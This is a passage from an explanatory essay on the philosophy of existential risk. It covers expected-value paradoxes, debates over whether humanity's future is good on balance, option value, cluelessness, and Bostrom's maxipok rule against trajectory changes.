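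The constant risk in Thorstad's Simple Model prevents this, because it makes long futures rare enough for the sum to converge. A disaster that could strike every group at once would also limit the total. Wilkinson accepts that such disasters may be possible and that endless expansion may be impossible. His argument requires only a nonzero probability that the future resembles the Aquila game, because mixing an undefined prospect with any ordinary one leaves the average undefined. Rejecting the argument on these grounds would therefore require giving his model a probability of exactly zero, which current physics does not seem to justify.

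If he is right, neither side of Greaves's inequality has a value. Extinction would be neither a loss of expected value, nor a gain, nor neutral. The same problem affects ordinary decisions. Saving a child's life might improve every possible outcome by the same amount, but we could not say it raised the expected value of the future.

One solution is to give less weight to extreme outcomes. If a future a million times as good counts as only a hundred times as good, and the same scaling applies throughout, the Aquila game has an average value. But this rejects the assumption that prospects with higher expected value are better, and Wilkinson looks for a solution that agrees with expected value wherever it exists.

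He considers Relative Expectation Theory, which lines up the outcomes of two options from worst to best and averages the differences between them. It gives the right answer about the child, since saving the child is better at every point. It can't compare the Aquila game with extinction, because the differences are then just the values of the game, and their average is undefined.

Wilkinson's proposal, Invariant Value Theory, removes an equally small share of probability from each end of the range of outcomes, such as the worst 1 per cent and the best 1 per cent, and averages the rest. The value of the prospect is what this average approaches as the removed shares shrink towards zero. In a version of the Aquila game where good and bad futures are equally likely, the two sides cancel and the value is zero. To compare two options, Wilkinson applies the same trimming to the differences between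 them. Reducing the risk of extinction is then an improvement if the possible futures lean towards good outcomes, neutral if they are evenly balanced, and harmful if they lean towards bad ones.

This restores the ranking of options but doesn't give the loss a usable size. If the futures tend towards good outcomes, the trimmed difference between survival and extinction grows without limit as the slivers shrink. Greaves's threshold is a fraction of that difference, so it also grows without limit and cannot separate a large loss from a small one.

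One objection to the theory itself is that the slivers need not be equal and could be, say, twice as large at the top. Wilkinson answers that only equal slivers give every symmetrical prospect the value at its midpoint. The theory also violates Independence, the condition in Hoff's theorem that concerns mixing two gambles with the same third one. Wilkinson replies that any theory that keeps Independence must give up some other plausible condition. He grants that even this theory might fail under more complicated models of the future.

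If the futures lean towards good outcomes, any increase in the chance of reaching them is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. For example, raising that chance by one in a trillion would be better than saving a billion lives today for certain. Wilkinson calls this result counterintuitive, but suspects that no faithful extension of expected value theory can avoid it.

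## Whether the future is worth having in expectation

Wilkinson's theory and ordinary expected-value calculations both favour reducing the risk of extinction only if humanity's possible futures are good on balance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue at length that this condition holds. They assume the total view and judge the future by the preferences we would have after ideal reflection rather than our current ones. They concentrate on futures in which our descendants settle space, because these would contain nearly all the beings who might ever live.

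Pilz, Bergman and colleagues later replied as a "red team", a group that sets out to find faults in a position. They chose the critical side before doing most of their research, but say they tried to leave out arguments they believed were wrong.

### Extending the present into the future

The simplest way to estimate the value of the future is to assume it will resemble the present on a larger scale. Most people say they are fairly content. In an American study that asked people how they felt at moments during the day, average happiness was 65 out of 100. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that human welfare is probably positive, though they note that people may overrate their lives, and that someone whose life is not worth living may keep living for the sake of their family.

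The estimate becomes much less certain when it includes animals. For every person alive there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, about 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Most farmed animals live on factory farms, where conditions probably make their lives not worth living. Many small wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully.

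Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which such a civilisation spreads through space. The result was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, and negative when they used the square root of that number. To see how the weighting can change the sign, suppose there are 100,000 insects for every person, and a person has a million times as many neurons as an insect. Before weighting, each person has a welfare of 1 and each insect has −1. With weighting by neuron count, an insect counts for a millionth of a person, so the insects subtract 0.1 and the total is 0.9 per person. With square roots, an insect counts for a thousandth of a person, so the insects subtract 100 and the total is −99.

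Whether insects feel anything is a very hard factual question, but how much a faint feeling should count against a strong one is partly an ethical question. Even a complete science of insect minds might therefore not settle whether total welfare is positive or negative.

Human survival also affects how many animals there are. Pilz and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the average person's effect on the environment prevents 14 million insect-years of life every year, mainly because people replace wild habitats. If insects' lives are bad on balance, this is a benefit of human survival. Human extinction would end that benefit if other animals survived, but a catastrophe that killed all life would also end the animals' suffering. The value of preventing human extinction therefore depends on which other species would die too.

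Even a slight chance that our descendants would spread wildlife to other planets could cancel the benefit of their ending all wild-animal suffering on Earth. If there is one chance in a million that they would fill a million planets with wildlife like the Earth's, then in expectation they would add one Earth's worth of wild animals, which is as many as they could help here.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it is unclear whether a future that extended the present would be good or bad overall, and they point out how little history there is to extrapolate from. Industrial society is about 200 years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for another 500 million years. They expect factory farming to shrink as people come to care more about animals and meat substitutes improve, but acknowledge that meat consumption per person has grown for more than 50 years. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress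 to reduce the suffering that people cause would have failed to foresee factory farming. People could make a similar mistake about digital minds, which may be even harder to sympathise with than chickens.

### What future people would want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's more general argument is about the aims of future people. Those aims might agree with the ones we would have after reflection, be indifferent to what we care about, or directly oppose it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think direct opposition is unlikely. Even a machine that cared only about making paperclips would not want to make anyone suffer, although it might kill people to use their atoms. Sadism and hatred exist, but far more people want others to be happy than want them to suffer, and laws forbid harming others much more often than they forbid helping them.

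Indifference is a greater danger than malice. Slave owners and factory farmers mostly wanted wealth or cheap meat, and the suffering was a side effect. Our descendants might create digital minds to do their work or populate their simulations, and these minds could vastly outnumber their makers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that such minds might suffer. But they expect people to create some minds purely to be happy, and with the same resources, those minds could produce far more happiness than minds designed for work would produce suffering.

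Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources. It spends 10 on creating happiness and 0.25 on creating suffering, the 40 to 1 ratio that Brauner and Grosse-Holz use in another estimate. Each unit spent this way produces 100 units of happiness or suffering. The other 89.75 units go to unrelated purposes, and each causes one unit of suffering as a side effect.

| Assumptions | Happiness | Suffering | Value |
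|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1,000 | 114.75 | 885.25 |
| Side effects are 12 times as bad | 1,000 | 1,102 | −102 |
| Suffering counts ten times as much as happiness | 1,000 | 114.75 | −147.5 |

If someone expects side effects 12 times as bad, their disagreement with Brauner and Grosse-Holz is factual, and evidence about digital minds or human indifference could in principle settle it. But giving suffering ten times the weight is compatible with accepting all of their factual estimates.

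It may also be harder to create something good than something bad. A world containing only mindless pleasure seems moderately good at best, while one containing only intense pain would be terrible. If a very good life also needs freedom, friendship, knowledge and real achievement, most attempts to create value will leave out at least one of these. In the example, if each unit spent on happiness produced only 10 units of value instead of 100, the total would be 100 − 114.75 = −14.75, even with suffering and happiness weighted equally.

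Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that future people will have better values than ours, because they will know more and have longer to reflect. But the values that spread most widely need not be the kindest. A group that wanted to fill the universe with life might expand faster than one that worried about how that life would feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that competition favours patience more than selfishness, since altruists who plan far ahead will also gather resources to do good later. They also quote Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. He thinks humane values have only mild control over the world today, and would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

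### Whether happiness can make up for any suffering

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the expected value of settling space is negative only on views that give relatively strong priority to preventing suffering. There are serious reasons to hold such a view. Imagine that one world has a billion people, each with a welfare of 100. Another has a billion people in agony, at −100, and 300 billion people with lives barely worth living, at 1. Total welfare is 100 billion in the first world and 300 billion − 100 billion = 200 billion in the second, so on the total view the second is twice as good. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and many people find it much harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion, which doesn't require anyone to suffer.

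Bergman, who wrote the red team's section on ethics, argues that some suffering may be too terrible for any amount of happiness to make up for. He would refuse a week of the worst possible torture however much happiness he could have in return, and he thinks a perfectly rational person who cared only about their own happiness would refuse it too. He suggests that the happiness needed to compensate for suffering might rise towards infinity as the suffering approaches some limit. A formula with this property is

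h(s) = s/(1 − s/100)

where s is the amount of suffering and h(s) is the happiness that would make up for it. Suffering of 10 requires about 11 units of happiness, suffering of 90 requires 900, and suffering of 99 requires 9,900. At 100 or above, no amount is enough.

The usual objection is that people routinely accept small risks of terrible things. Anyone who walks to a shop runs a tiny risk of being kidnapped and tortured. If no happiness could make up for torture, it seems that nobody should take that walk for a pleasant snack. Bergman accepts that this sounds wrong but finds it no stranger than some implications of the total view.

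His position also doesn't settle whether extinction would be better than survival. Extreme suffering could continue without humanity, among wild animals or elsewhere in the universe, so someone with his view has to ask which outcome would contain less of it.

### Suffering that our descendants might relieve

Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that the universe may already contain much suffering, perhaps among extraterrestrials or in beings whose moral importance nobody has yet recognised. If so, our descendants could do good by reducing it, even in the view of someone who sees no value in creating happy lives.

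They support this with a rough estimate, which they describe as "wild guesses". There is a 20 per cent chance that the universe already contains such beings. If it does, altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on relieving suffering. For every unit of resources that people spend on creating suffering, they spend 40 on altruistic purposes. The amount they could expect to spend on relief is therefore

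0.20 × 0.25 × 40 = 2

units for every unit spent on causing suffering. If both kinds of spending are equally efficient, human survival reduces suffering on balance.

The result depends heavily on the ratio of 40 to 1. The break-even ratio is 20 to 1. At 10 to 1, people would spend only half a unit on relief for every unit spent on creating suffering, which would reverse the conclusion. The ratio also depends on what counts as altruism, since some people would see spreading life as a gift even if the new lives contained a great deal of pain. The estimate also assumes that what people do for their own benefit has, on average, no effect on existing suffering. Pilz and colleagues add that settlers might bring wild animals and so spread suffering to planets that had none.

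If humanity went extinct, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or extraterrestrials might settle the region that humanity would have occupied. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think we would probably like the resulting future less than a human one, because our values depend partly on human culture and the structure of human brains.

This gives pessimists a reason to prevent extinction only if other settlers are likely enough and bad enough. Suppose a human future is worth −100, and there is a 25 per cent chance that others would settle space if humans went extinct. Extinction would then be worse only if their future was worth less than −400. Brauner and Grosse-Holz grant that beings with alien aims might create less of anything we care about, good or bad. Such beings might also arrive millions of years later and settle less of space.

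The comparison is different if a misaligned artificial intelligence kills everyone, because the AI would probably settle space itself. Pessimists would then have reason to prevent the extinction if they expected the AI's future to be even slightly worse than a human one.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Like Rozendal, Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that measures against extinction also prevent disasters that leave survivors. Their rough estimate is that the long-term benefit of preventing such disasters is about half that of preventing extinction.

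They expect a world recovering from collapse to develop dangerous technologies with more hostility and less care. They also fear that its values would be worse than ours, because present moral progress seems unusual in history and nobody understands its causes well enough to be confident it would resume. The researcher Paul Christiano disagrees. He thinks that people who rebuilt civilisation after a collapse would recover most of the Earth's potential for doing good, as long as moral reflection continued.

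A collapse would also make it somewhat less likely that people would settle space. An optimist would count this as a further harm, but a pessimist would count it as a benefit that could outweigh the damage to people's values. Someone who mainly wants to prevent disasters that leave survivors might also achieve more by working on them directly than by funding projects designed to prevent extinction.

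Even so, the side effects of measures against extinction can change a person's verdict. Bergman thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it would be good, in expectation, to press a button that reduced the risk of extinction and changed nothing else. For the measures people actually take, considered together, he puts the chance at 75 per cent. He thinks these measures also make recoverable collapses less likely, and that work on aligning AI reduces the risk of vast suffering.

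### A low ceiling on goodness and no floor under badness

All these estimates assume that a future with twice as much happiness is twice as good. Many people doubt this for very large amounts of happiness, and dropping the assumption can make the expected value of survival negative for a different reason.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, peaceful and wonderfully happy on a restored Earth or beyond it. Suppose we could either have this utopia for certain or take a gamble with a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. MacAskill and Assadi's intuition is that no better future would justify the gamble. This suggests that goodness has a ceiling and that the utopia comes fairly close to it.

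Badness seems to work differently. If beings in agony filled the solar system, ten times as many of them would plausibly be about ten times as bad. A gamble between the larger hell and a painless end would then be better than the certainty of the smaller hell, as long as the larger hell had a probability below one in ten. (The paper attaches this condition to the probability of a painless end, which seems to be a slip.) Since a hell can always be made larger, badness would have no limit.

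Humanity could in principle reach about 10²² star systems. If the ceiling on goodness has a value of 1, and someone used every one of those systems to produce as much suffering as possible, the result would be at least as bad as −10²². Suppose this happens with probability p, and that every other possible future reaches the ceiling. The expected value of survival is then

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10²²

which is negative if p is more than about one in 10²². That is roughly the chance of a fair coin landing heads 73 times in a row, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that the true probability is lower. Raising the ceiling a million times would raise the threshold to one in 10¹⁶, or about 53 heads in a row.

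MacAskill and Assadi use the argument against people who rely on a ceiling to defend Dichotomy, the claim that likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless. They do not conclude that humanity should die out, and they still consider reducing existential risk important.

The argument doesn't apply to the total view, which puts no ceiling on how good the future can be. On that view, 10²² star systems full of happiness could be as good as the same number full of suffering would be bad, so whether the future has positive expected value depends on which is more likely. Someone who wants to keep the ceiling could add a floor on how bad the future can be, but would then have to say that a large enough hell hardly gets worse as more people enter it. MacAskill and Assadi find this very implausible. A person can therefore weigh pain and happiness equally in everyday life and still assign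 survival a negative value, because they treat very large amounts of the two differently.

### Leaving the decision to later generations

Humanity may not need to settle now whether its future is worth having. Extinction is permanent, but people who survive could learn more about what is good and act on it. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if we are deeply unsure of our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving the ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. MacAskill similarly suggested in 2014 that a surviving humanity could still choose to die out later or greatly reduce its numbers.

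Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, so its expected value is zero. If later generations could discover which future they faced, and would painlessly end the bad one before it began, the expected value of survival would rise from zero to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

In *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of the thesis on the long term, Rozendal objects that an option has value only if people are able and willing to use it. Later generations would have to recognise that the future looked bad, care enough to change course, and have the power and coordination to do so. But people that wise, altruistic and well organised would probably already be heading for a good future. In the worst futures, people are likely to be powerful but cruel, indifferent or unable to cooperate, and such people would not use the option well.

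Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same point with an example. They suppose that indifferent and good people are equally likely to control the future, and that a view focused on suffering and a balanced view are equally likely to be right. The table gives the value of settling space in each case.

| Correct view | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on suffering | −100 | −10 |
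| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75. Good people would decide against settling space if they learned that the suffering-focused view was correct. That would replace −10 with zero and raise the average to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5. If indifferent people also stopped whenever the result would be bad, the average would be 25 and the option would be worth 28.75. More than nine tenths of the option's possible value is therefore in futures where people are indifferent and would not use it.

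Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option's value at 0.07 in a separate model, where the value of the future had a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9. They also point out that deciding not to settle space requires near-perfect coordination, because a single group that left anyway could begin to spread.

Rozendal allows for some exceptions. Wise people might be in a bad situation that they could not improve in any other way, or a small group of altruists might be able to end humanity without risking something worse. But the power to end humanity is dangerous whoever holds it, since a small group could also use it when the future looked excellent.

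The option value reply is most convincing to someone who trusts future people but is unsure which moral view is correct. If we can't tell whether a quiet life on Earth is better than settling the galaxy, thoughtful descendants may well decide better than we would. The reply does little to reassure someone who mainly fears that future people will be cruel or indifferent.

### If nobody can predict the sign

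*Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that we may know too little about the distant future to say whether it will be good or bad. Political and economic experts do little better than chance at forecasting five years ahead. Some demographers think nobody should project population more than about 30 years ahead, yet common estimates of the value of the future assume people will have good lives for 100 million to 10 billion years.

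Kruus distinguishes two degrees of ignorance. If we are entirely ignorant, we have no reason to think a good future more likely than an equally bad one. We should therefore give every utopia the same probability as a dystopia of the same size, which makes the expected value of the long-term future zero. If we are only partly ignorant, we can favour good futures to some extent but should allow for the uncertainty in our calculations.

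Complete ignorance would greatly reduce the case for preventing extinction. Kruus returns to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 250-billion-dollar proposal for protection against disease, which on their figures could save a year of life for as little as 12.5 cents. If only the eight billion people alive today count, with 50 years left each, an extinction would cost 4 × 10¹¹ years of life instead of 10¹⁶. With 0.02 such catastrophes expected per century and a 1 per cent reduction in that figure, the cost becomes

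250 billion/(0.02 × 0.01 × 4 × 10¹¹) = 3,125 dollars

per year of life, compared with about 100 dollars for the charities that GiveWell recommends. Kruus reports that the spending would still match those charities on one of six estimates. That is difficult to reconcile with this calculation, which already uses the most favourable estimate of the danger, but either way the proposal loses most of its advantage.

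Very little knowledge would restore that advantage. Kruus calculates that a 50.1 per cent probability of a good future would make the spending competitive again. In a simplified version of the calculation, the future contains 10¹⁶ years of life, which are either all good or all equally bad. A 50.1 per cent probability that they are good then gives an expected net gain of 0.002 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹³ years, and the spending costs 62.50 dollars per year gained. If catastrophes were a hundred times less likely, the required probability would rise to about 56 per cent.

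The expected value of the future also depends on how many people will live in it. Kruus finds that if the population declines as Geruso and Spears project, even a future that was certain to be good would not have the astronomical value that longtermists usually claim.

Complete ignorance about whether the future will be good is hard to defend, because people try to make their lives go well much more often than they try to make them go badly. This seems to be at least slight evidence for a good future, and if the future is very large, a probability of 50.1 per cent is enough for a large expected gain. But someone who thinks a good future is only 49.9 per cent likely gets an equally large expected loss, and anyone who gives suffering slightly more weight than happiness can get a negative total even at 50.1 per cent. The expected value of a very large future is close to zero only if the probabilities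 and moral weights balance almost exactly.

### Acting without knowing the sign

Doubt about the value of the future does not justify trying to end it. Any attempt would threaten billions of people who want to live, and would be more likely to cause a terrible disaster with survivors than to cause extinction. It would also make enemies of nearly everyone whose cooperation is needed to reduce suffering. At most, a negative expected value is a reason to spend time and money on something other than preventing extinction, and even that reason must be weighed against the deaths that extinction would cause.

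Moral uncertainty affects both optimists and pessimists. Suppose humanity, if it survives, has an 80 per cent chance of a good future worth 100 and a 20 per cent chance of a terrible one worth −100. Someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight would value the terrible future at −1,000.

| | Suffering has equal weight | Suffering has ten times the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of survival | 60 | −120 |
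| Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Moving one percentage point from the terrible future to the good one | 2 | 11 |

Someone who gives the second view a 20 per cent probability calculates an expected value of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (−120) = 24. Survival is still worth having, but less than half as much as on the optimistic view alone. The expected value becomes negative if that probability exceeds one third. This calculation has the same weakness as the one about the billion-year plateau, since it assumes that a unit of value on one view equals a unit on the other.

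People who disagree about extinction can still agree about the last row and work together to make a surviving civilisation less cruel, for example by protecting digital minds from abuse or preventing anyone from taking permanent control of the world. MacAskill and Assadi favour this kind of work because decisions in the coming century might fix values and institutions for a very long time. Greaves and MacAskill argued earlier, in a passage that Kruus quotes, that their case for working on AI safety would hold even if the continuation of civilisation were bad in expectation. In the scenarios they consider, a long-lasting civilisation will exist either way, and the work would make it better.

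Improving the future may be harder than preventing extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that we know of specific dangers in this century and have reasonable ideas for reducing them, but that it is less clear how to change people's values for millions of years. Kruus shares this worry. On the table's figures, someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally should prefer to prevent extinction if a given effort could reduce its risk by more than about 3.3 percentage points for every percentage point of probability it could shift from the terrible future to the good one. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight should prefer to improve the future whatever the ratio, as long as the effort has some chance of working.

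## Whether the loss is all or nothing

Anyone who weighs preventing extinction against improving a surviving civilisation assumes that some surviving futures are much better than others. Bostrom's best-known practical advice ignores most of those differences. He recommends that people acting out of impartial concern for humanity follow a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He describes the rule as at best a first suggestion, since preventing disaster is not the only moral aim.

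### A loss function with one step

Maxipok corresponds to a loss function with only two values. Suppose the loss is zero for every OK outcome and L for every existential catastrophe. If p is the probability of a catastrophe, then

expected loss = p × L + (1 − p) × 0 = pL

The action with the lowest p always has the lowest expected loss, so ranking the actions doesn't require knowing L. This is an advantage when estimates of L differ by many orders of magnitude.

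Maxipok's ranking of policies can be wrong if OK outcomes differ in value. Suppose the best future is worth 100, a mediocre but acceptable one 60, and a catastrophe zero. One policy has a 90 per cent chance of the best future and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, so its expected value is 90. Another has a 95 per cent chance of the mediocre future and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, so its expected value is 57. The second policy ranks higher under maxipok because its risk of catastrophe is half as large.

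*Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the contrast with curves that plot the value of the future against the quality of people's choices. If extinction and utopia are the only possible long-run outcomes, the curve is a step, where the value stays low until people choose well enough to survive, then jumps to its maximum and stays there. If extinction is unlikely but surviving futures vary, the curve rises gradually. The curve can also have both a jump and a slope. Maxipok suits the step, because on the other curves people can gain a lot by choosing better even when survival is not in doubt.

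### Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's concession

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that the far future matters most but denied that this makes reducing existential risk the top priority. Beckstead calls any lasting difference to how the future goes a trajectory change, and preventing a catastrophe is only one way to make one. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so a little later, so his invention mainly brought progress forward. But the United States Constitution could easily have been different, and it is now hard to alter.

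Small trajectory changes could be worth a great deal. If the future contains 10¹⁶ equally good lives, making it one millionth better is worth as much as 10¹⁰ lives, and so is reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million. Beckstead grants that extinction is a far bigger problem than a slightly worse set of social norms, but we can't tell from the size of a problem how much a given effort would achieve.

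Bostrom replied, in an email that Beckstead published with the post, that getting stuck forever in a radically worse condition already counts as an existential catastrophe. He conceded that the concept is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If many plausible futures vary continuously in value, the concept becomes "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices", and people need a more complicated calculation.

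He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division. Extinction is all or nothing, and many sufficiently good civilisations might "over time asymptote to the optimal track". He also warned against weakening a principle until it is certain to be correct, because that ends with the advice to maximise expected good, which gives no guidance. This is a fair defence of having a simple rule, but whether maxipok is the right one depends on how the values of possible futures are distributed.

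### Splitting an action's effect in two

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi separate the two ways in which an action can change the expected value of the future. They compare each action x with a baseline b, in which people simply waste the time or money they control. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, and a catastrophe is worth zero. The gain from the action is

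ΔEV = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of a catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how valuable the future would be if no catastrophe occurred.

They apply the distinction to a case called *Strong World Government*. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. If survival without the government is worth 100, the figures are as follows.

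| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential impact | (1 − 0.99) × 100 | +1 |
| Trajectory impact | 1 × (95 − 100) | −5 |
| Overall | 95 − 99 | −4 |

Under maxipok, we should choose the government, because a future worth 95 is plainly OK. But expected value is higher without it. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent, or if later generations lost less than 1 per cent of the future's value because of it.

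A single example can't show how often maxipok gives bad advice, so MacAskill and Assadi restate it as the general claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action close to the best overall is also about as close to the best at reducing existential risk. The assumption of Dichotomy would support this claim. In their precise version of Dichotomy, possible futures cluster around two values, one near zero and one very high, and nothing people do can move the outcome outside these clusters.

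Dichotomy supports maxipok only if people can meaningfully change the chance of catastrophe and differences within each cluster are small. Suppose futures in the good cluster have values from 99 to 100, and those in the bad cluster have values near 0. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points then gains about 5, while improving a future already in the good cluster gains at most 1. But if people could cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, they would gain about 0.1, and improvements within the good cluster could gain more.

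MacAskill and Assadi take three defences of Dichotomy seriously, although it seems doubtful at first sight. A permanent dictator, for example, could use the world's resources for good, for evil or for anything in between.

### Convergence on good societies

Bostrom's remark about civilisations approaching an optimal track suggests one defence of treating the loss as all or nothing. Perhaps any society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value will improve until it achieves 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi compare this with a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

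A dictator who lived forever might never come to pursue what is good. He could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it if he thought that moral knowledge would change his aims. Even without a dictator, people might misunderstand what is good, put their own interests first, or find that earlier decisions prevent them from acting on their values. Competition between societies might push them all in one direction, but people who understood that pressure could agree to resist it.

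A more careful version of the defence relies on wealth. People's interest in spending on themselves fades as they get richer, while their interest in moral causes may not. Suppose someone's utility from spending x on themselves and y on moral causes is

U = 1,000 × ln(x) + 0.001 × y

If this person has already spent x on themselves, spending one more unit that way adds 1,000/x to their utility, while spending it on moral causes adds 0.001. The two are equal when x is one million, so the person spends the first million on themselves and everything after that on moral causes. With a fortune of a trillion, they give away 99.9999 per cent. If nearly everyone in a very rich future had even this weak concern for morality, most resources would go to moral ends.

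MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires do not fade in this way. People might want to live as long as physics allows, or to collect star systems as others collect stamps. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their combined demand for wealth has no limit. Moral spending can also be misguided, such as building endless temples to a favourite god. The wealth argument therefore gives a reason to expect people to spend on what they *believe* is good, but not to expect those beliefs to be right.

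### An upper limit on value

The common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people suggests another defence. If there is a limit to how good a future can be, and if many surviving civilisations would come close to it, then survival secures nearly all of the possible value. Suppose S is the total welfare in the universe and its value is

V = S/(S + 1)

which never reaches 1. Futures with a total welfare of 100 and 1,000 have values of 0.990 and 0.999, so they are almost equally good. Extinction before anything of value had happened would leave zero.

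The limit has to be in a fairly narrow range. If it is too high, most futures in which humanity survives will fall well short of it. If it is so low that humanity has almost reached it, there is little value left to gain, and extinction would not be an enormous loss.

A limit on total value also makes the importance of our choices depend on what happens elsewhere. Under the formula above, if there is nothing else in the universe, a human future with a welfare of 5 has 92 per cent of the value of one with a welfare of 10. If ancient societies and alien civilisations already contribute a welfare of 1,000, the first future adds only about 50 per cent as much value as the second. The curve is nearly straight over such a small range, so doubling the welfare nearly doubles the gain, and good futures are no longer close in value. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that ancient or alien lives should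 affect what is best to do today, but anyone who thinks total value is limited in this way has to accept that they do.

The defence also leaves out terrible futures. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, outcomes with negative value could span an enormous range, and making a terrible future less bad could matter more than anything else.

### The best uses of resources

The remaining defence, almost the opposite of an upper limit on value, is that the best way to use matter and energy may be so much better than the alternatives that only a civilisation that finds it will create much value. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be a computer that produces as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy. The test they suggest is whether ordinary good uses of resources are on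 average less than a thousandth as valuable as the nearly best ones.

Whether the loss is all or nothing depends on how the uses of resources that people are likely to choose compare in value with the best uses. The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't show that the loss is all or nothing, because people can deliberately produce very rare arrangements, such as working cars.

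Evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the happiness before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceptions of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than their physical causes, and pleasure may do the same.

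People's attitudes to gambles provide some evidence against extreme differences. Suppose you could choose between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and otherwise ten neutral years. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times as good as the best you have had, the gamble would have the higher expected value. MacAskill and Assadi think the guaranteed ten years are better, or at least not clearly worse. But they add that humans did not evolve to be happy, so other minds might be capable of far greater joy. They remain undecided overall.

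A commenter on *Past and future trajectory changes* is more confident. In the commenter's example, our descendants try hard to give everyone a wonderful life but wrongly insist on staying biological when they could be digital, so the same resources might support only a thousandth as many people. The commenter argues that there could be many other such mistakes, and that any one of them would reduce the value of the future to almost nothing compared with the best. The post's author replied that a universe full of happy biological beings did not seem close to worthless, even if staying biological was a mistake.

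If the commenter is right, even a decision that made the happy biological future certain would be an existential catastrophe, because an ideal future a thousand times as good would make up most of the expected value with only a 1 per cent chance of happening. This version of Dichotomy supports maxipok as worded, but following the rule would then mean aiming for a nearly perfect future, which is very different from just trying to survive.

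### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than everything else, the future as a whole might have an intermediate value, because different groups could control different parts of space. Suppose a share s of all resources goes to groups that produce valorium, at 1,000 per unit, and the rest produces 1 per unit. The average value per unit is

1,000s + (1 − s)

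which is 300.7 if the share is 30 per cent and 310.7 if it is 31 per cent. Shifting a single percentage point of resources towards better values therefore gains about 1 per cent of the best possible future, and nobody would call the difference a catastrophe avoided. Individuals can also divide their own wealth between good and poor uses. The same point counts against convergence, since some groups may converge on a good society while others do not.

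One reader of the paper replied that division into a vast number of groups would support Dichotomy. If a million territories each had an independent 30 per cent chance of producing valorium, the share that produced it would almost certainly be between 29.8 and 30.2 per cent. All surviving futures would then be about equally good, and the main task would be to survive until the division. But Dichotomy also requires that nobody can change the average. If better institutions could raise each territory's chance from 30 to 31 per cent, the value of survival would rise by about 3 per cent.

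MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Nobody knows whether societies will converge, whether value has a limit, or how extreme the best uses of resources are. Averaging a two-cluster distribution with a spread-out one puts some probability in the middle, so someone who thinks Dichotomy is probably true should still give weight to trajectory changes. For example, a person might give Dichotomy a 70 per cent probability and compare two projects. The first would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, gaining 1 unit of value whether or not Dichotomy holds. The second would make survival 5 per cent better, gaining about 5 units if Dichotomy is false and nothing if it is true. The second project is better because its expected value is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units. The person would have to be more than 80 per cent confident in Dichotomy to prefer the first.

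This calculation assumes that the stakes are the same in both cases. MacAskill and Assadi admit that Dichotomy could still dominate if the best futures would be far better in the cases where it is true. That might follow from the defence based on valorium, but it is hard to say where such reasoning should end. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent probability to the best uses being a thousand times better than others, 1 per cent to their being a hundred thousand times better, and 0.1 per cent to ten million times. These possibilities contribute 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to the average, and more extreme ones would contribute even more, so the average has no finite value. This is a good reason to distrust the method of comparison, though it does not show that the stakes are equal.

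### Whether smaller changes can last

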